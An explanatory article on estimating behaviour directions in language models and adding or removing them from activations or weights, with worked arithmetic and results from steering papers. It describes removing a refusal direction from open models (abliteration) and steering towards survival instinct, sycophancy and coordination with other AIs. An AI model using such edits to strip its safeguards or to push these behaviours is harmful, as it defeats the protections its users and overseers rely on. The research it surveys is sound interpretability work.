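# Tools for removing and adding behaviour directions in the decoder layers of language models

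## Decoder layers, the residual stream and behaviour directions

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of similarly built blocks called decoder layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for every token in the text and passes on a revised list. The numbers computed during a run are the model's activations. The weights are a separate set of numbers, fixed by training, that stay the same for every text.

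Researchers can change a trained model's behaviour without further training by editing its activations. They run the model on contrasting prompts, estimate a direction in the activations associated with a behaviour, such as writing formally or refusing a request, and then add or remove that direction. This requires the behaviour to line up reasonably well with a direction, which not every behaviour does.

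### One token through a decoder layer

Each token enters the model as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that the program looks up in a learned table. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, one of the models used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The model then processes the vector in a fixed order, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes for current designs.

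The layer first normalises a copy of the vector. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the square root of the average squared entry. For (1, 7), the squares average 25, so each entry is divided by 5, giving (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) gives the same result, so the next step receives the vector's proportions but not its overall size. A learned gain then multiplies each entry separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as families that use RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.

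Attention comes next and is the only part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. It consists of several heads. Each head computes weights, which sum to one, for the current token and every earlier one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices and sums the results in proportion to the weights. The layer adds the heads' combined output to the vector from before normalisation.

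A second normalisation follows, and then the feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on each token alone. It multiplies the normalised vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The layer adds this output as well. With x for the vector that enters, m for the vector halfway and y for the vector that leaves:

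m = x + Attention(Norm(x), and the same for earlier tokens)

y = m + MLP(Norm(m))

The next layer takes y as input and repeats the six steps with different weights. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The attention and MLP parts only add to the vector, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This view of transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes the residual stream as the only channel between layers and between token positions. The stream is an obvious place to intervene because a change made after layer 10 affects layer 11 and every layer above it,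 and also reaches later tokens through attention.

According to *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, often by several orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. An added vector large enough to overwhelm the stream in an early layer may therefore have little effect in a late one.

The other complication is that some models, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, normalise the output of each block before adding it to the stream, as *Peri-LN* (2025) describes. These models are often broadly called post-norm, although *Peri-LN* uses "peri-normalisation" and keeps "Post-LN" for designs that normalise the sum of the stream and the block's output. This placement especially complicates edits to stored weights, because the normalisation rescales the edited matrix's output.

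### Length, dot product and projection

The geometry is easier to show with vectors of two numbers instead of 1,600. The length of the vector (3, 4) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. This is called a unit vector, and it represents only a direction. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. For (10, 5) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10.

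Let (10, 5) be an activation and the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) a behaviour direction. Their dot product, 10, is the activation's component along the direction, i.e. how far the activation extends that way. Multiplying the unit vector by this component gives the projection, (6, 8). Subtracting the projection from the activation leaves (4, −3). The dot product of this remainder with the direction is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the two are perpendicular, or orthogonal, and the remainder has no component along the direction.

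Activation addition, also called steering, adds a multiple of a behaviour direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding five times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the example activation (10, 5) gives (13, 9) and raises its component along the direction from 10 to 15. Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along the direction, which changes the same example to (4, −3) and reduces the component to zero.

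### Why a behaviour might correspond to a direction

One can compute a direction from any two sets of prompts, even if the model itself does not represent the difference between them as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

Word vectors supplied much of the early motivation. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave three reasons to expect such structure in networks generally:

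- A neuron computes a dot product between its input and its weights, so an output that grows with the strength of a match is what the simplest algorithms produce anyway.
- If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Other arrangements take more layers.
- Giving features separate directions may let a network generalise beyond the cases close to its training examples, and so learn from less data.

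All of this makes linear representations plausible, but it doesn't come close to showing that a large trained model has them. Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks and said it was unclear how much of what they found carries over to large ones.

The same work explains why directions interfere with each other. A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere somewhat. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that once a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, at least one pair cannot be perpendicular. Editing one direction can therefore change other features unintentionally. Suppose that in the two-number example a second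 feature lies along (1, 0). Removing the first direction moved the activation from (10, 5) to (4, −3), so the second feature fell from 10 to 4.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and other studies in the survey found that models represent numbers as spirals. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

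How clearly a concept appears as a linear direction can depend on details that look minor. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, did not. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, but researchers keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. One study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other behaviours got its best results at layer 15 of 28.

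They conclude that a testable claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of texts. It must also state whether it asserts that the activations contain the information in linear form or that later layers use the information to produce the output. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can show the first, but only an intervention can show the second. Behaviour editing depends on the second claim, because removing a direction that predicts refusal perfectly may still have no effect.

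In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested activation addition on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Success varied widely between behaviours. Steering was more reliable where the individual contrasts in the training data pointed in similar directions, and where examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the estimated direction. Braun interprets this to mean that steering becomes unreliable where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results come from only one model, but anyone can check both predictors before relying on a direction. A sensible default is to test each behaviour separately in each model.

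### Changing the prompt, the activations or the weights

Someone who wants more formal answers from a model has three broad options. The first is to change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to write formally. The model then runs the same computation on a different input.

Another method leaves the prompt as it is and changes the activations during the run. A program adds or removes a direction at one or more layers, and the computation continues from the changed activations. When the program stops intervening, the model works as it did originally.

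The last option is to change the stored weights. Fine-tuning changes them through further training, while a direction-based edit calculates the new weights directly. The altered weights can be saved as a new model, which keeps the changed behaviour wherever it runs and needs no extra code. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proved that a certain change to the weights has the same effect as applying directional ablation to the activations at every layer.

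(A program can also interfere after the model has computed its probabilities, by changing how it picks the next token. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, count this as a fourth kind of control.)

Anyone who can send text to a model can change its prompt. The other two options require access to the model's internals, which researchers call white-box access. A hosted chat service keeps the vectors between layers and the weight files on the provider's machines, so an outsider can't add a direction to those vectors or edit the weight matrices. In practice, these methods are available to the company that runs a model and to anyone who downloads one with published weights.

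Prompting is much easier than editing a model's internals, but Turner and colleagues argued that no prompt may be able to produce some behaviours. For example, a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would give eloquent mathematics a low probability whatever the prompt, because it had seen no examples. Editing the model's activations might turn on eloquence and mathematical ability together. They offered this as a conjecture, and their experiments on sentiment, toxicity and topic do not settle it.

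### From steering vectors to toolkits

Researchers were pushing activations towards a desired output before the current methods existed. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations during generation. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for "steering vectors" by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains networks. They had to run a new search for every vector.

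In August 2023, Turner and colleagues used subtraction instead of a search to find a direction. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added it to the activations in later runs. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues extended this work in *Representation Engineering* to detecting concepts such as honesty, emotion and power-seeking in a model, as well as controlling them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, published that December, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs of prompts because a single pair gives a noisy direction.

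In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues estimated one refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and tested both edits on it. Their paper also presented the weight edit alongside the two run-time edits, and a good deal of later software builds on that combination.

TransformerLens and baukit, two libraries for inspecting and changing activations, date from 2022, before these papers. Miehling and colleagues list later tools: the code of the representation-engineering project in 2023, pyvene in 2024, EasySteer, EasyEdit2 and Dialz in 2025, and vLLM.hook in 2026. They found that most of these tools cover a single kind of control. Their own toolkit, which IBM Research released in 2026, offers prompt, weight, activation and decoding methods through one interface. It breaks every activation edit into four choices: how to estimate the direction from data, which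 layers to change, what operation to apply there, and when to apply it.

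## Estimating a direction from contrasting prompts

Adding or removing a direction first requires estimating it as a vector. The usual estimate is the difference in means, i.e. the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the prompts and where in the model to record activations is harder, because a poor choice still yields a vector without raising an error.

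### Difference in means, step by step

Take formal tone as the behaviour, and suppose that the model's vectors have only three entries.

1. Choose two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour. Here one set asks for formal writing, such as "Write a formal email asking for a day off", and the other asks for the same things in a casual tone.
2. Insert each prompt into the model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. Chat models learned to answer in this format, and some behave poorly without it.
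3. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one stated layer and one stated token. Say that two formal prompts give (4, 7, 1) and (6, 5, 1), and their casual counterparts give (1, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 0).
4. Average each set entry by entry. The formal mean is (5, 6, 1) and the casual mean is (2, 2, 1).
5. Subtract the casual mean from the formal one, which gives (3, 4, 0).
6. Divide the difference by its length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The result is the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

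The casual prompts differ from each other in the third entry, but this variation averages out, so r has a zero there. The length of r, 5, is the distance between the two means, and adding the full difference to the casual mean gives the formal mean. Arditi and colleagues add the full difference when they steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, first scales it to length 1. In this example, a strength of 2 would therefore add a vector of length 10 in the first set-up and length 2 in the second.

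Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts per set, and Wu and colleagues used 72. Braun measured how quickly the estimate settles as the number of contrasting pairs grows. For each sample size, he compared the vectors from 25 small random samples of pairs with a vector from 500 pairs. He used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

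Researchers agree less about which token to record. Arditi and colleagues used the template tokens that follow the request. These tokens are identical in every prompt, so the subtraction cancels their own contribution, and attention has already brought in information from the whole request. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, used the last prompt token and abandoned averages over the whole prompt after unpromising preliminary tests. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, averaged over the whole prompt. Other methods average over the tokens of the model's answer, which captures the behaviour as it happens but also the particular words that express it.

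### Other ways to estimate the vector

Difference in means is one of several estimators, and they don't all look for the same thing.

| Method | What it computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | The vector from one average activation to the other | Two sets of examples |
| Paired contrasts | The average of the differences within pairs | Pairs that differ only in the behaviour |
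| Principal components | The direction along which activations, or differences between them, vary most | Recorded activations, plus a separate decision on the sign |
| Probe weights | The direction that best predicts which set an activation came from | Labelled activations and a short training run |
| Gradient descent | The added vector that makes the desired answers most probable | Example answers and repeated passes back through the model |
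| Sparse autoencoder | A large dictionary of directions, a few of which suffice to rebuild any one activation | Many unlabelled activations, a long training run, and labels for the results |

The formula barely changes for paired contrasts. The two pairs in the example differ by (3, 5, −1) and (3, 3, 1), which average to (3, 4, 0), the same result as before. Pairing makes it easier to hold everything except the behaviour constant. It also shows whether the individual differences point in similar directions, which Braun found to predict reliable steering. In the example, their cosine similarity is 0.89.

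Cui and Chen built pairs automatically from multiple-choice questions that a model had got wrong, joining each question once to the correct answer and once to the model's answer. They compared this with an unpaired version, which contrasts the questions a model answered correctly with those it answered wrongly. The paired version did best on ten tests of social bias, while the unpaired version did best on three tests of moral judgement. No version gave consistent gains on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

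Principal component analysis can miss the behaviour. The version that Wu and colleagues tested takes only the positive set, subtracts its mean and finds the direction of greatest variance. In the example, the formal prompts (4, 7, 1) and (6, 5, 1) vary only along (1, −1, 0), which describes how formal prompts differ from one another and is almost perpendicular to r. Linear artificial tomography, a variant from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering, avoids this by taking differences between randomly paired examples from both sets, scaling each difference to length 1, and finding the main direction among them.

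A probe is a classifier, so it gives less weight to noisy entries. Suppose that in a larger sample the second entry has four times the variance of the others within each set. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with a closed formula, would divide that entry by four, turning (3, 4, 0) into (3, 1, 0). The new direction separates the sets better, but adding a multiple of it cannot move the casual mean onto the formal one. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the discriminant direction and the difference in means coincide when the activations within each set vary equally in every direction.

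They also point out that the difference in means can miss an entry that perfectly separates the two sets of prompts. For example, if an entry is +2 for half the formal prompts, −2 for the other half and 0 for every casual prompt, both means are 0 and so is their difference. Pham and colleagues deal with such cases by passing the activations through a random non-linear map into a larger space and taking the difference in means there.

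Gradient descent trains a vector directly on the model's output, adjusting it until the model assigns high probability to the example answers. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions before anyone has specified a behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared the approaches on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. Their new method, which combines probe and gradient training, was the only activation method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning at steering. Difference in means was among the best at detecting concepts in text, and it beat sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that last result, reporting that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

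Rankings also change with the behaviour. In experiments by Xenos and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, a baseline using principal components scored 0.53 out of 2 on AxBench concepts, against 0.48 for difference in means. On personality traits, difference in means scored higher, with 77.2 out of 100 against 72.7 for principal components. Difference in means looks like a reasonable default because it needs no training and anyone can check the calculation.

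### Choosing among layers and tokens

A direction recorded at layer 10 usually differs from one recorded at layer 20, so researchers often compute a candidate for every combination of layer and token. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request gives 160 candidates. Testing the candidates by intervening on the model is the convincing way to choose among them, because only an intervention shows whether later layers use a direction.

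Arditi and colleagues made this selection with 32 further prompts from each set. They measured three things for every candidate:

- how far removing it lowered the odds of a refusal on requests that the model normally refuses
- whether adding it produced refusals on harmless requests
- how far removing it shifted the model's token probabilities on harmless requests, measured by KL divergence

They discarded candidates that failed to produce refusals when added, or whose divergence reached 0.1, and chose the remaining candidate whose removal had the largest effect. For speed, they estimated the odds of a refusal from the first token of the answer instead of generating whole answers. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output may encode only the opening words of a refusal, and removing it would block only those words.

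The same scheme works for formal tone. A researcher would add each candidate while the model answers neutral held-out requests, rate the formality of the answers, and reject any candidate that noticeably changes answers where tone should not matter, such as sums. With 160 candidates and only 32 prompts per set, the best candidate's score is probably partly due to luck. Arditi and colleagues therefore kept the final test prompts separate from both earlier groups.

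Across their 13 models, the chosen layer was anywhere from 26% to 78% of the way through the network. In nine models, the best token was the last one before the answer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) also found no universal best layer. Across directions for 53 traits, the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3 8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng, Emami and Choi's grid of five layers and six strengths took about 10 to 13 GPU-hours per trait when they did not restrict answer length.

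Because searches take this much compute, some researchers fix the layer in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) sets its layers as fixed fractions of each model's depth. This also removes one opportunity to overfit, but if steering then fails, the behaviour may be more accessible at another layer.

### When the prompt sets differ in something else

Subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common on average. Suppose that most of the formal prompts came from law firms and that the third entry tracks legal topics. The formal mean might then be (5, 6, 6) instead of (5, 6, 1). The difference becomes (3, 4, 5) and the unit direction roughly (0.42, 0.57, 0.71). The largest entry in the "formal tone" direction now tracks legal content. Adding this direction would push every answer towards law, and removing it could damage the model's legal answers.

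Xenos and colleagues produced this fault deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average of all class means from the concept's own mean. With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic direction accounts for the drop.

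Their own method does not require knowing the topic. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts, and projects the mean shift onto them. With the skewed set, the method scored 0.543, and the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.071 to the topic direction. The method requires activations for several other concepts, which someone who wants a single direction may not have.

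Even benchmark data can contain mismatches. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the positive answers, while the model they planned to steer wrote the negative ones. They also chose positive instructions that fit the concept's genre but drew the negative ones from a mix of text, code and mathematics. A direction for a programming concept could therefore also represent that the text is code and that GPT-4o mini wrote it.

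The form of the answer can also distort a direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that had to decide whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models succeeded almost exactly when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures captured a preference for one label rather than better reasoning. Testing the vector on items that follow a different rule revealed this. Principal components failed in the same way, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%.

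Estimating a refusal direction presents a similar difficulty, whether refusal has one direction or several. The usual prompt sets contrast harmful requests, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it answers. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) notes evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a direction estimated from these sets may well contain both.

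The dataset also seems to affect how reliably steering works. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the behaviours with the most erratic steering overlapped somewhat between models, and attributed part of the unreliability to the data.

### Checks on a direction

The most direct safeguard is to match the prompts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a template with 100 subjects to produce pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The prompts in each pair differ by one word, so topic and length have little effect on the vector, but it may represent that word more than the emotion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) matches longer requests. Each of its 269 groups contains two requests that a model refuses for different reasons, and a minimally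 edited version of each that removes the reason for refusal but keeps the topic, key terms and structure.

Researchers can also estimate a direction first and then test whether it tracks topic. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote the 32 prompts used to estimate a direction, keeping their subjects but changing the kind of refusal they invited, and then estimated the direction again. From this and related tests, they concluded that their directions mainly track the reason for the refusal, not the subject. However, topic matching can go too far. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports that it left too small a difference to be usable in the model he tested.

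A split-half test shows whether an estimate is stable. The researcher divides each set of prompts in two, estimates a direction from each half, and compares the two directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this for 1,036 concepts, with 500 stories per side in each half. Some concepts have very similar directions, such as "warmth versus coldness" and "empathy versus indifference", which have a cosine similarity of 0.943 in one layer of Qwen3 8B. Still, every concept in all three models was at least 2.4 times further from its nearest neighbour than sampling noise would explain. The test cannot detect contamination that is present in both halves. If 90% of the formal prompts concern law, the two halves will produce closely matching directions that are largely about law.

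Researchers also use random directions to test whether any vector of the same length would have had the same effect. They draw a random vector, scale it to the length of the estimated one, and apply it at the same layer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes this control alongside nine ways of estimating a direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used eight random directions for each of four models and counted an effect only if it exceeded the random average by more than 3.5 standard deviations. A direction contaminated by topic can still pass this test, because a topic vector also has a real and specific effect.

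To deal with that, Kocielnik and colleagues also built twelve directions for shortcuts they suspected, including task wording, quantities and answer format, and subtracted those components from the steering vectors. They studied risk-taking in two games, in which a model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. One of the instructions used to build their vectors told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so a vector might encode "choose a large number" rather than risk-taking. After the subtraction, vectors built from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games kept 74%. This check addresses contamination more directly than the others here, but it covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

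### Persona vectors

Writing good contrasting prompts by hand is slow. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated it for character traits, so the user only has to describe the trait. From that description, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message), one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The vector is the average activation over the tokens of the answers that show the trait minus the average over the tokens of the other answers. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, and checked their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, against human ratings.

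The answers are scored because a model does not always follow its system prompt. Without a filter, polite answers could end up in the "rude" set and shrink the difference. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the original recipe with 20 questions per trait and keeps an answer only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence.

Other successors mostly use the pipeline at a larger scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts each, and keeps only traits with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differ by 50 points or more. *PERSONA* (2026) varies the model that writes the prompts. Vectors for Llama 3 8B still worked well when small open models wrote the prompts, so the method does not depend on one proprietary system.

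Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits, and their results give a better idea of where the approach fails. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added little. A trait was steerable if the score started lower and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and barely moved. In Qwen3 8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and five. The pipeline needs positive examples from the model itself, and gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any for the remaining trait, "evil", which left nothing to average.

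Results for the natural category need careful interpretation, because a trait that starts with a score of 95 has almost no room to rise, however good its vector is. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it scored its own answers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with random vectors or shuffled labels, so some of the gains may not be specific to the trait.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a more serious limit when they compared vectors from five methods that start from descriptions of a personality, one of them modelled on persona vectors, across their four models. These vectors beat the random controls in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test on questionnaires about personality and risk, but in none of the 40 combinations for the two games. Vectors estimated from the model's own choices beat the controls in all 16 of their game combinations but had only weak effects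 on the questionnaires. These results cover only one trait in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they are a good reason to estimate a direction from examples of the behaviour itself where possible, and to test it on what the model does as well as on how it describes itself.

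## Adding a direction to the activations

Adding a direction takes one line of arithmetic. If h is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer, v is the direction and a is the strength, the edited vector is

h' = h + a·v

For example, if h = (4, 3, 2), the strength is 0.5, and the formal mean minus the casual mean is v = (3, 4, 0), then half of v is (1.5, 2, 0) and h' = (5.5, 5, 2). The component along the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) rises from 4.8 to 7.3, while the components perpendicular to r stay the same. The casual mean has a component of 2.8 along r and the formal mean has one of 7.8, so the edit moves this token from 40% to 90% of the way from the casual mean to the formal mean along r.

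The rise of 2.5 is the strength times the length of v, and it is the same for every token. An activation already at the formal mean of 7.8 would therefore rise to 10.3. Several later methods try to correct this overshoot.

### Layer, tokens, sign and strength

Most experiments edit a single layer near the middle. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Nina Panickssery (whom later papers often cite as Rimsky) and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. For all seven behaviours, the effect peaked at about the same depth, a little over a third of the way through. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used the 32nd of 64 layers in Qwen2.5 32B, on the grounds that steering usually works best at half depth. However, when Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, the sixth of its 48 layers worked best.

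A layer sweep can mislead if it uses the same multiplier at every layer, as Panickssery and colleagues' did. They acknowledge that the best multiplier may differ between layers, so a layer that looks poor may only have needed a different multiplier. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) edited all layers at once, which mostly avoided the need to choose one.

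Adding a direction also requires choosing which tokens to change. Turner and colleagues changed only the first few tokens of the prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues changed every token after the prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, changed only the last token, which is enough when the answer is a single letter. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that editing every token limits how strong the edit can be before the text gets worse, and that editing a smaller, well-chosen set might work better.

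A negative strength pushes the activations away from the behaviour. With a = −0.5, the example becomes (2.5, 1, 2) and its component along the direction falls to 2.3. Removing the direction would bring that component to zero.

Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the papers scale their vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled theirs so that a multiplier of 1 gave a vector of the same length for every behaviour. In the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues multiplied a concept's unit vector by a chosen factor and by the largest activation they had measured for that concept.

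### One pair of prompts

Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. The program runs the model on two short prompts, padding the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens. It records what enters the chosen layer at each position and subtracts one prompt's values from the other's. This gives a short series of vectors, one per position, instead of a single vector. The program multiplies these vectors by the strength and adds them to the activations at the opening tokens of the user's prompt. Miehling and colleagues point out that this happens only in the first pass through the model, so nothing is added to the tokens generated afterwards.

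The wedding vector was built from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. The edited model also predicted wedding-related sentences from web pages better, and other sentences about as well as before. Vectors for other topics, each built from a single word, made on-topic continuations 5–20% more frequent, but the method failed for "art".

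Turner and colleagues then tested whether two larger models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 3 8B, could continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. OPT's success rate rose from 44.5% to 56.4% when turning negative reviews positive, and from 17.5% to 43.2% when turning positive reviews negative. Fluency fell in both cases, with a measure of how improbable the text was under another model more than doubling. Toxicity scores fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, but only from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with.

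The paper's claim that these results are better than prompting is weakly supported, because Turner and colleagues reused baseline figures from an earlier paper, in which prompted OPT produced very disfluent text and more toxic text than it did without a prompt. They listed examples of vectors that failed and said they had not examined effects on reasoning. Their striking sample texts were the best of three attempts. The experiments do establish that a vector from two short prompts can change a model's topic and tone, which was far from obvious in 2023.

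### Hundreds of pairs

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, computes a vector from many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The program records the residual stream at the answer letter and averages the difference between the two prompts over all pairs. During generation, it adds the resulting vector to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

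The behaviours came from research on AI risk and included corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from humans), a preference for immediate reward, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 held-out questions. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to show the behaviour.

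| Behaviour | Unchanged | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

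The vector beat the system prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two gave the highest score on five. The sycophancy score barely changed, and adding the vector lowered it slightly. But in free-text answers from the 7B model, adding the sycophancy vector raised GPT-4's ratings of the behaviour. With only 50 questions per behaviour, small differences in the table mean little. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

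Fine-tuning the 7B model on the same questions took ten minutes on two GPUs, while computing a vector took less than five minutes on one. For three behaviours, adding or subtracting the vector moved the fine-tuned model's free-text answers further in both directions. For refusal, adding the vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less, so the effects of the two interventions are not simply additive.

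Panickssery and colleagues also estimated vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which has had no chat training, and added them to the chat model. These vectors worked too, especially around the middle layers, so chat training seems to have left at least some of these directions largely unchanged.

### Why more strength stops helping

In the theory set out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the strength grows. The simplest case shows why. Suppose that the model chooses between a formal and a casual word, and that each unit of strength raises the formal word's score by 2 relative to the casual one. If the gap starts at −4, the softmax gives the formal word a probability of

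p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2a))

This is 2% at strength 0, 12% at 1, 50% at 2, 88% at 3 and 98% at 4. A weak edit can therefore seem to do nothing, while a slightly stronger one changes the answer completely. Adding more strength after that has almost no further effect. Other concepts may stay unchanged if their directions are nearly perpendicular to the vector, but they can also shift.

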